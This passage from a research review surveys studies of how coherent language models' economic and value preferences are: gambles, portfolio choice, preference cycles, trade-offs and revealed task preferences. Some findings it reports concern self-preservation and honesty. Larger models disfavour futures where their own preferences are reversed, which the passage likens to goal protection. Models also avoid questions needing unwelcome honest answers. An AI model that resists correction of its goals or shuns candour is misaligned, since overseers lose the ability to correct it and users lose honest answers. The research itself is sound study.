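Bini and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by only 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 on the belief questions. When the sentence instead told the models to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors, the share of rational answers to the preference questions fell by 3.9 points.

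The team tried two longer prompts on the three questions based on prospect theory. One gave a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility and didn't help. The other summarised Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told the model to avoid the mistakes they describe. This second prompt cut rational answers by about 29 points and raised human-like answers by about 20.

We might expect this last result from a system that continues text in a likely way, since a page about certainty effects and loss aversion makes choices that fit those patterns more likely to come next. It also shows that a model can have the theory in its prompt and still not apply it. In that respect the models resemble Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects, who endorsed axioms about as often whether or not they later broke them.

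### Reasoning models and the highest average payoff

All twelve of these models were conversational. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared conversational models with reasoning models. They tested 20 models and 360 people in the US on three pairs of gambles:

| | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
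| Pair 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| Pair 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

They also turned each pair into losses, so that pair 2 became an 80% chance of losing $5,000 or a certain loss of $3,500. Some prompts stated the odds, while others gave a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs for the model to judge each option from. The team also swapped the order of the options and varied whether they asked for an explanation. In all, they asked each model 324 questions, ten times each.

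For each question, they recorded how often a model chose each option. They then correlated these rates with the choices of a risk-neutral benchmark, which always takes the option with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means the model's choice rates rise and fall exactly with the benchmark's, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1. Four conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5, and people had a correlation of 0.14. None of the seven models closely resembled people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42.

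The reasoning models were also more stable than the conversational ones. Swapping the options hardly affected them but often changed what the conversational models chose. Seeing histories of payoffs moved the leading reasoning models moderately away from the benchmark, while it moved the conversational models a long way from it and towards people's choices. People, by contrast, moved closer to the benchmark when they saw histories.

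Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to the benchmark, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that improvement. The prompts asked for a choice "plus" an explanation, so many models may have chosen first and justified the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues say they didn't test whether the order of choice and explanation matters.

### What the benchmark can't distinguish

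Under the benchmark, taking the certain $3,500 in pair 2 is an error, even for someone who is simply cautious. A low correlation therefore doesn't distinguish incoherent choosers from coherent ones who dislike risk. Ge and colleagues also deliberately chose gambles on which people tend to depart from the benchmark.

Their measure of framing has a similar problem. They were surprised that people seemed much less affected than conversational models by whether a gamble involved gains or losses. But their score is highest for a chooser whose preference flips when gains become losses. The risk-neutral chooser they use as a benchmark flips because the option with the higher average gain also has the higher average loss. A person who takes a certain $3,500 gain but gambles to avoid a certain $3,500 loss, as prospect theory predicts, also flips and gets the highest score. A cautious expected utility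 maximizer might take the certain option both times and be scored as inconsistent. As with Frederick's gambles, the gain and the loss are different outcomes, so this score doesn't measure invariance in the way that the $1,000 and $2,000 question does.

Three pairs are also too few to show that the reasoning models are risk-neutral. Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory to each chooser's answers. When the prompt stated the odds, GPT-5.1's exponents were 0.87 for the value function and 0.81 for the weighting function, compared with 0.87 and 0.79 for people. The fits differed mainly in how reliably each chooser acted on its valuations, and people's choices between losses looked nearly random. These estimates are fragile, since another version of the formula put people's exponents at 0.04 and 0.13. But a chooser with GPT-5.1's fitted exponents and no noise matches the risk-neutral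 benchmark on all three pairs, for both gains and losses. GPT-5.1 could therefore be risk-neutral, or it could have preferences with mild human-like distortions and rarely make mistakes in acting on them.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Bini and colleagues found that newer and larger models chose more like people, while Ge and colleagues found that the strongest reasoning models chose almost as if by calculation. The two studies tested different models. The newest in Bini's comparison came out in 2024, before reasoning models were common, so its trend describes how conversational models changed as they grew. Ge's conversational models are newer, but the order of the options still affected their choices.

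The studies also define rationality differently, and each definition accepts some choices that the other rejects. In the question about $1,000 and $2,000, both options lead to $1,500 on average, so a risk-neutral chooser could take the certain gain and then gamble on the loss. Bini and colleagues count that pair of answers as irrational. Their definition does allow taking the certain $3,500 in Ge's second pair, which a risk-neutral chooser would reject.

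The two studies partly agree on the effect of size alone. Ge and colleagues found that larger open models (whose weights anyone can download) tended to be closer to both people and the benchmark than smaller ones. This is possible because people and the benchmark are almost uncorrelated, so a model can move towards one without moving away from the other. A small model that mostly picks whichever option comes first will resemble neither. If a larger model responds more to the sums and the odds, it can come to resemble both.

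Memorization complicates both studies. Bini and colleagues used questions close to the published originals, which almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, along with many discussions of how people answer them. A human-like answer could therefore repeat the textbook result from memory. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers to reduce this risk, but their first pair is one of Kahneman and Tversky's with the sums divided by 25.

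That pair is also only half of Kahneman and Tversky's test of independence, which needs a matching choice where one option is certain. Neither team gave models both halves of an Allais-type problem. Their results are evidence about framing, unknown odds and caution, but not about whether scale removes the particular anomaly that led economists to doubt the theory.

### Consistent rankings, unstable odds

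Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, generated their own choice problems instead of using textbook ones. They described investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely the returns vary) and asked twelve models to choose between them. Each model had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The researchers could read the internal score behind each letter directly for the seven open models, but mostly estimated it for the five commercial ones by asking the same question many times.

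They then tested several conditions from economics. No model favoured a portfolio with a lower return and more risk over one with a higher return and less risk. The models' rankings were also largely transitive. Four models produced no circular preferences, and the least consistent, Claude 4.5 Haiku, was transitive in 86% of the sets of three portfolios that could reveal a circular preference.

Buchanan and Foster asked every question in both orders and averaged the two results before checking for circles, which would have removed any circle caused only by the order of the options. When the two portfolios were identical, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 4 31B almost always chose the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias costs nothing because the portfolios are the same. But in Ge's study, order also swayed the conversational models' choices between different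 gambles.

The models did worst when the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and more risk than either of the other two. Economists call the condition that such an option shouldn't matter the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite its name, it is different from the independence axiom, which is about mixing gambles. Buchanan and Foster scored each model as

score = 2 / (1 + factor by which the odds between the original two changed)

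A model whose odds don't change scores 1. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12 on average, which corresponds to odds that change about fifteenfold. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.92, and within two families the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. But larger models also had stronger preferences, which automatically lowers the score. Buchanan and Foster estimated a scale for each model that converts value, in percentage points of return, into odds. Dividing the change in log odds by this scale roughly expresses the third portfolio's effect on each model in percentage points of return.

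| Model | Transitivity | Score with a third option | Scale | Implied shift in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 4.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 3.0 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 2.4 points |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 2.6 points |

The conversion is rough because it starts from averages, but by this measure the irrelevant portfolio moved the larger Llama model's valuations somewhat less than the smaller one's, and moved the two Qwen models' by about the same amount. The larger models look more erratic mainly because less noise hides the effect. Scale made the rankings slightly more transitive in both pairs, but it didn't clearly reduce the irrelevant portfolio's influence.

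A sampling setting can have a similar effect to model size. Helzner estimated how reliably GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility when they sorted insurance claims or bet on Ellsberg-style urns. Varying the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, made a detectable difference in only two of the four combinations of model and task. The method can't test for Ellsberg's pattern, because it assumes that the model attaches definite probabilities to the colours.

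All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk. The researchers summarised each model's attitude with one number, β:

value = expected return − β × (standard deviation² + expected return²)

Their estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011. That difference is enough to reverse the choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15% and one with 12% and 40%. With β at 0.003, the first is worth 5.2 and the second 6.8, so the model chooses the riskier one. With β at 0.011, they are worth 3.1 and −7.2, so it chooses the safer one. Both models are consistent with expected utility, but people who hand investment decisions to them may get quite different portfolios.

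### A game with an infinite average payoff

The experiment with the largest and most recent set of models uses a very old problem, the St. Petersburg game. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and you win $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the average payoff (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8 …), so the average is infinite, but people offer only small sums to play. Expected utility theory can explain this, since the game is worth exactly $4 to someone whose utility is the logarithm of her winnings.

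In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, for the most they would pay. They switched off step-by-step reasoning for most of the models. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite answer, and the median was $10, which looks like ordinary human caution.

The team then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its average payoff to $21. Of the 28 models, 26 bid exactly $21, whereas people would probably offer the same as before or a little less.

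The limited game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays much less, so a coherent chooser, however cautious, can't value it more highly. Yet at least half of the models had bid $10 or less for the original, so at least 12 of the 28 offered more for the worse game. This isn't a well-known human anomaly either. One likely explanation is that the models answered the famous version with the kind of number people give, and treated the unfamiliar version as an arithmetic problem.

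Other variations had similar effects. When a prompt said that the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed price, 13 of the 28 models bid $100 per game, the most the player could afford. When a prompt gave the player either $100 or $10,000 and offered a single game, 13 models bid nearly the whole amount. Huang and colleagues relied on earlier research for human behaviour and didn't test people on the same prompts, but the comparison between the full game and the shorter one needs no human data.

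### Which part of training matters?

Bini and colleagues conjectured that models become more human-like because developers rely increasingly on human feedback, training that favours answers people rate highly. All twelve of their models were trained this way, so their comparison can't show what this training contributes.

Two other results suggest that its effect is modest. Huang and colleagues compared three Qwen models before and after instruction tuning, the stage in which a raw text predictor learns to follow requests. Tuning lowered the models' bids in 25 of 48 comparisons, which brought them closer to the sums that people offer. But the bids responded to changes in the game in a human-like way in only 5 of 42 cases after tuning, up from 2 before. Ge and colleagues examined saved versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models, from successive stages of training. Training on preferences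 between pairs of answers made no systematic difference to the models' choices. Companies may use human feedback in other ways and on a larger scale, so this evidence doesn't rule the conjecture out. Another possibility is that larger models predict human text better and therefore reproduce more of what people say about gambles.

The evidence suggests that training in mathematics moves reasoning models closer to risk-neutral choice. Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of Qwen2.5 and Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters, and of Qwen3, with 30 billion. When the prompt stated the odds, each reasoning version was far closer to the risk-neutral benchmark than its conversational counterpart. Even the small Qwen2.5 model trained for mathematics behaved like the leading reasoning models, so on these questions the kind of training mattered more than size.

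The advantage didn't always hold when models were given histories of payoffs. Ge's estimate of how reliably the small mathematics model acted on its valuations of gains fell from 1,000, the maximum the method allowed, to 7. The larger Qwen3 reasoning model stayed close to the benchmark.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of training, because a reasoning model also works through a problem before it answers, and that may change its choices too. Training in mathematics rewards a model for finding the one correct answer, so the model may treat "Which would you prefer?" as a request for the option with the highest average payoff. This would make it consistent on simple gambles, but the consistency would come from how it interprets the question. The bids of $21 in the shortened St. Petersburg game show how this habit can produce a contradiction when a model applies it to one version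 of a problem and not to another.

Training a model directly on choices can also change its preferences without making it larger. Buchanan and Foster trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one to choose as if its β were 0.0001 (almost risk-neutral) and the other as if it were 0.0045 (more cautious). On portfolios not seen in training, they measured β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both versions also became nearly indifferent between identical portfolios, scoring about 0.99 compared with 0.84 before. The influence of an irrelevant third option was harder to remove, as the score rose from 0.92 to 0.95 in the nearly risk-neutral version but fell to 0.80 in the cautious one.

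## Do a language model's preferences form one consistent ranking?

Buchanan and Foster's models had few circular preferences, but they chose only between investment portfolios. A chooser whose preferences are complete and transitive can also rank things with little in common, such as a pet parrot and a fall in global poverty, in a single order. A model that could do this would have part of the coherence Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected of capable AI, even if it still mishandled textbook gambles.

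### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a consistent preference ranking in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, some about the model itself ("You receive a kayak") and others about the world ("An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation"). The model saw two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and had to reply with the letter of the one it preferred. The team usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

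There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the team asked about only some of them, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value and that they had rarely compared. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The chance that the model picks x over y is

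P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ uses the normal (bell) curve to turn the result into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

Suppose the average utilities are 0 for a kayak, 0.8 for a horse and 2 for $500,000, and every variance is 0.5, so the number under the square root is 1. The model then picks the horse over the kayak 79% of the time and the money over the horse 88% of the time. From those two results alone, the formula would predict that the model picks the money over the kayak 98% of the time, because the gap between them is 2. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on held-out pairs like this one. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the more frequent choice, so this one would have counted as correct even if the model had taken the money only 55% of the time. Held-out accuracy therefore tests the order of the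 outcomes much more than the distances between them.

To compare models, the team used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. They describe the results as effects of scale, although MMLU doesn't measure a model's size. Higher-scoring models had firmer preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices better. They also produced fewer cycles, or circular preferences. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models did so in fewer than 1%.

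Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility. They added gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and inferred each gamble's utility from the model's choices, as they had for other outcomes. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $100 has a utility of 0.6, the gamble should have a utility of 0.3. The average error was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. The same was true for "implicit" gambles, where the model had to supply the odds itself. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should match the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For implicit gambles, the correlation between the error and the MMLU score was −0.68, so benchmark scores account for a bit less than half of the variation in error between models.

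This is a real test, because the fitting procedure doesn't force a gamble's utility to match its expected utility. But a model could match expected utility quite closely on average and still make both of Allais's choices. Someone who treats a 50% chance as if it were 42%, as in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, values a coin toss only 0.08 too low on a scale where the two prizes are worth 0 and 1. Some of the correlation may also reflect understanding more than coherence, since the models ranged from GPT-4o down to one with half a billion parameters, which may have had trouble following the questions.

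Two further results suggest that the ranking is more than a by-product of the A-or-B format. When the team asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The team then trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A probe might be measuring something related, such as how pleasant a description sounds, but it doesn't depend on how the question was worded.

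### Fewer cycles or less noise?

A model can produce fewer preference cycles because its ranking improves or because it expresses an existing ranking with fewer errors. For example, we can apply the Thurstonian formula to a chooser who always values three outcomes in the same order, with equal gaps between neighbours.

| Noise in each comparison | Picks the better of two neighbours | Sets of three that come out circular |
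|---|---|---|
| Twice the gap | 69% | 16% |
| Equal to the gap | 84% | 4% |
| Half the gap | 98% | 0.05% |

The ranking is identical in every row. We would see cycles fall to below 1% if models of all abilities had much the same ranking and the more capable ones expressed it more reliably. That would be a gain in sampling consistency.

But decisiveness alone can't produce the result. A model that picked its answers arbitrarily but repeated them every time would still produce cycles in a quarter of cases. The strongest models in the study were decisive and had few cycles, so they had a ranking of some sort.

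The rate of circular preferences also depends on which outcomes are compared. People's circular preferences are mostly among options they value about equally, such as cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar. A set that includes an asteroid strike will rarely be circular. A model may therefore have a very low cycle rate over a varied list even if its preferences among similarly valued options are inconsistent, and a dealer would look for a money pump among those options.

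### When the answer depends on the order

Even strong models sometimes picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o often favoured A in pairs where it had no firm preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over the two orders of each pair, which turned these answers into 50–50 splits, before they counted cycles or fitted utilities.

They argue that averaging is correct because always picking A is how a model's indifference shows up when it has to choose. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices much better after averaging, which they took as strong evidence for this interpretation.

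A plain bias towards one position would have the same effect. Suppose a model values x slightly more than y, by 0.3, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 0.5. With noise of 1, the model picks x 79% of the time when x comes first and 42% of the time when x comes second. The average is 60%, close to the 62% it would show with no bias. Averaging the two orders removes the bias and improves the fit, although the model was never indifferent. Adding something small to one option, the test that Levi's account suggested, would help separate the two explanations. An indifferent model should take "a kayak and $10" over a horse in either position, but a model with a strong bias may keep picking whichever option comes first.

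A person using the model will usually ask once, with the options in one order, and a choice that depends on that order violates invariance. So the study shows a consistent ranking underneath the order effects, but it doesn't show that the model's individual answers are consistent.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead left position effects in when they counted cycles. They tested 20 models from ten companies and ranked them on a broad index of intelligence tests, because many of the models score close to the maximum on MMLU. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to do the one it chose. On a set of questions like those people post on Quora, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). The team then excluded models with a strong position bias, defined as choosing one position at least 76% of the time between equally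 attractive tasks. Among the remaining 14 models the correlation was −0.60, but it was weaker and no longer statistically significant when calculated from the models' ranks. On a set of occupational tasks, the correlation was only −0.25 among the remaining 13 models, which could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a chooser with circular preferences is incoherent whatever causes them. This is fair if the question is whether more capable models behave more coherently. But the improvement in these results comes partly from weak models that choose options by their position, so the results tell us less about whether preferences become better ordered once models are capable enough to stop doing this.

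### When a model may decline to choose

Forcing a model to answer A or B makes it look as if it satisfies completeness. The model can't output that the two outcomes are equally good, that it can't compare them, or that the answer depends on something the question left out.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models those extra answers. They used 16 values drawn from principles that AI companies have published, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Each model said which of two values mattered more, and separately chose between two actions in dilemmas where each action served different values. The team could infer a ranking from the model's choices across 3,000 dilemmas and compare it with the ranking the model had stated.

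When the models compared the values themselves and could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", every model gave one of those answers in at least 48% of comparisons, and one did in all of them. Many also avoided choosing in the dilemmas, and versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma.

Allowing neutral answers changed how well a model's ranking of its stated values agreed with the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.2 when both parts forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could decline to compare values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could decline in both parts, few decisive answers remained, and many models' two rankings were unrelated or opposed. When only the stated part allowed neutral answers, more capable models' rankings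 also tended to agree better (a rank correlation of 0.58 between capability and agreement across 16 models). This trend did not appear when both parts forced a choice.

Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before building the rankings, so the rise to 0.7 shows that models' firm priorities carry over to cases, but it doesn't show that models have a priority between every pair of values. They warn that forced choices are highly sensitive to wording and generalize poorly, citing 2025 work by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

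"Depends" is often a sensible answer, from a person or a model, to the question of whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. Models might decline to choose less often between more specific outcomes, such as a kayak and a horse. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how firmly a model chose, which treats a firm answer as a sign that the model has a preference. Mahajan's results suggest that models would not give some of those firm answers if they were free to decline.

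### Trade-offs that don't add up

If we know only that someone prefers a horse to a kayak, we know very little about how much more she would pay for the horse. Many of the intended uses of a utility function, and several of the worries about AI, depend on how strong preferences are.

Mazeika and colleagues did estimate amounts. For a good such as lives saved in a given country, they fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

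U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If two countries both have an *a* of 1 and their *b* values differ by 2.3, one life in the country with the higher *b* is worth ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. On this basis they reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny favouring any country if asked directly.

These curves fitted closely, but they are strange as a measure of value. With a logarithm, going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100,000 to a million. A planner who took this literally would give up 900,000 lives in one place to save 90 in another. Even if the curve summarises a model's answers to separate questions well, the model may not make the trades the curve implies.

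Luhan Mikaelson, Derek Shiller and Hayley Clatterbuck tested trade-offs more directly in 2025. A model played a game for points in which earning the maximum would bring a penalty, such as being shut down. A player with a stable trade-off should give up points once the penalty is bad enough and keep doing so as it gets worse. The researchers found clear trade-offs in only a minority of cases.

The most detailed test is in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models a written description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. In the first, the models estimated the most this person would pay for an item. In the second, they saw two offers with prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

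Suppose a model says that a traveler would pay up to $400 for flight 1 and up to $450 for flight 2, and the airlines charge $360 and $380. Flight 1 then leaves her $40 better off and flight 2 leaves her $70 better off. If the model is asked to compare the two offers directly, it should reply that flight 2 could cost $30 more and still match flight 1. If it instead replies that flight 2 would have to be $20 cheaper to match flight 1, then valuing the flights separately favors flight 2, while comparing them directly favors flight 1. This is close to the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people.

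Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers to cancel most of the random variation. They then gave each item the dollar value that best fitted all the answers, without assuming which features mattered. The answers formed nine groups, each covering one description and one type of purchase. For five of the six models, even the best-fitting values missed the answers by more than chance could explain in all nine groups. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this happened in four groups.

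| Model | Typical misfit, flights | Typical misfit, apartments | Typical misfit, hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The percentages are shares of the average listed price. Qwen had the largest misfit for hotels but failed the statistical test least often, probably because its answers varied so much that the test had little power. Counting failed tests can therefore make a noisy model look more coherent than a precise one. The three leading commercial models had smaller misfits than the others on hotels, but not consistently on flights.

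Answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, depending on the model. They clearly implied opposite choices in 2% to 12.5%. So the models' order of preference was mostly stable but the amounts were not, and most of this inconsistency would not have shown up in a test of how well a ranking fits pairwise choices.

The models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so their answers may reflect poor judgement of a stranger rather than incoherent preferences of their own. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people's prices are known to be inconsistent. The test also assumes that an item's value doesn't depend on how much money the person has left, which may not be true of rent.

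### Principles and cases

All of the choices in the Mazeika study are stated preferences, meaning the model picks which imagined outcome it prefers and the choice has no effect. Some of the findings would be alarming if the same ranking controlled what a model does. For example, larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which resembles Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes.

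*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) was an early comparison of models' answers to general questions with their choices in particular cases. It used 23 general questions, each worded ten ways, with specific cases to match. For example, a model might be asked whether people put looks before money in choosing a partner, and then, playing a character called Peter, to choose between a very attractive woman who earns $70,000 and an average-looking one who earns $90,000. If its answers support a principle in nine of ten wordings but its choices follow that principle in half of the cases, its deviation is 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

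Not every deviation is an inconsistency. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and a related case involves sacrificing two. Someone can consistently accept the first and refuse the second. An opinion about what people generally look for in a partner also doesn't commit anyone to choosing a partner that way. Wang and colleagues point out that the cases are as hypothetical as the principles, so both sides of the comparison are stated preferences.

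A model's ranking of values can also change with the length of its answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave open models from five families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They ranked 301 values by the actions each model chose in short answers. They also asked for long answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, in order of importance to the model, and ranked the values by how early they appeared. The two rankings were only weakly correlated, and rankings from long answers of different lengths often agreed poorly too. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences improved the agreement modestly. Larger models might be more consistent.

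Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, inferred preferences from medical decisions instead of general principles. For each patient, a model estimated the chance of an illness and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The team then looked for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained the model's decisions.

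If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, the best decision depends on the chance of illness:

| Chance of illness | Cost of diagnosing | Cost of ruling out | Cost of deferring | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

Yamin and colleagues measured how often each model made the best decision under the fitted costs. They also asked each model to report its own costs and ran the same check on those.

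| | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs the model reported | 58.0% | 24.2% | 41.2% | 54.8% |
| Costs fitted to its decisions | 74.6% | 82.2% | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt | 100% | 86.9% | 94.5% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions better than the models' own reports do, which supports the idea that the models have preferences they can't accurately put into words. In some settings, though, the models deferred almost every time, so the match was easier to achieve than the figures suggest.

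Each model was fairly consistent within one version of the prompt, so the last row looks almost perfectly coherent, but the fitted costs differed between versions. When the team added a model's own earlier probability estimate to the prompt, the model deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. A model that was already using that estimate would have had no reason to change. This is a failure of invariance, which fitting one version at a time can't detect.

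Telling a model what to value had mixed results. When Yamin's team told models which costs to use, the costs fitted to the models' decisions usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5, these costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model a summary of its own stated ranking of values before the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and consistently made the match worse for Claude models.

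### Choosing work and doing it

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model's choice has a consequence, because it then has to carry out the task. They offered three kinds of choice:

- a shorter or longer version of the same task, some of them tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words) and some creative (writing metaphors or crossword clues)
- one of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 in ten categories
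- one of two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations

Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, even when tedious and other tasks needed the same amount of text, and more capable models showed this more strongly. Nearly every model preferred questions in a "leisure" category, which the team had made by letting models write about whatever they liked and then composing questions that those texts would answer. Models avoided requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements, and questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was usually large enough for it to choose the favourite 97% of the time.

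Wang and colleagues argue that these are real preferences, and that training objectives don't easily explain some of them. Developers reward models for doing tedious work. Models also receive a lot of training in programming, yet they would rather explain a concept than troubleshoot a problem. Different models also had similar preferences, with a typical correlation between two models' rankings of 0.79 for question categories and about 0.5 to 0.6 for occupational tasks.

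This is better evidence than answers about hypothetical kayaks, though it is less clear what a model gives up when it chooses. Economists pay people according to their choices so that a careless answer loses them money, but a model that picks the longer list of temperatures only has to produce more text. The leisure result may also be less surprising than it seems, since the team built those questions from the kind of text models already tend to write. A system that continues text in likely ways might favour a prompt that leads to such text without wanting anything. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose, so the choice would count as a preference under either explanation.

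### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as people usually do. They used the Thurstonian method to estimate the rankings of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and a set of government policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. The rankings were therefore as orderly as Mazeika's results would suggest.

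Each model then wrote an essay, a summary for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work was the best. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

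Across 8,400 pairs of texts, work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. With that many pairs, a sizable effect should have been visible.

The models had room to improve, as other changes to the prompt showed.

| Change to the prompt | Win rate | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
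|---|---|---|
| Preferred instead of dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Exhortation to do excellent work | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

So the judges could recognise better work, and the models could produce it when prompted to. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that the preferences will motivate a model in other settings.

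Their result fits several explanations. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although they did respond to one kind of promise, that success would fund something harmful. Their work then won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no sponsor, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, so the low win rate may be more a trained reaction to harmful text than a weighing of consequences. Developers may also have trained models to put the same effort into a task regardless of who benefits, which most users would want. In that case the preferences could be real but have no influence on effort. Zhou and Ackerman didn't compare models by ability, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the link between preferences and effort grows stronger in more capable systems.

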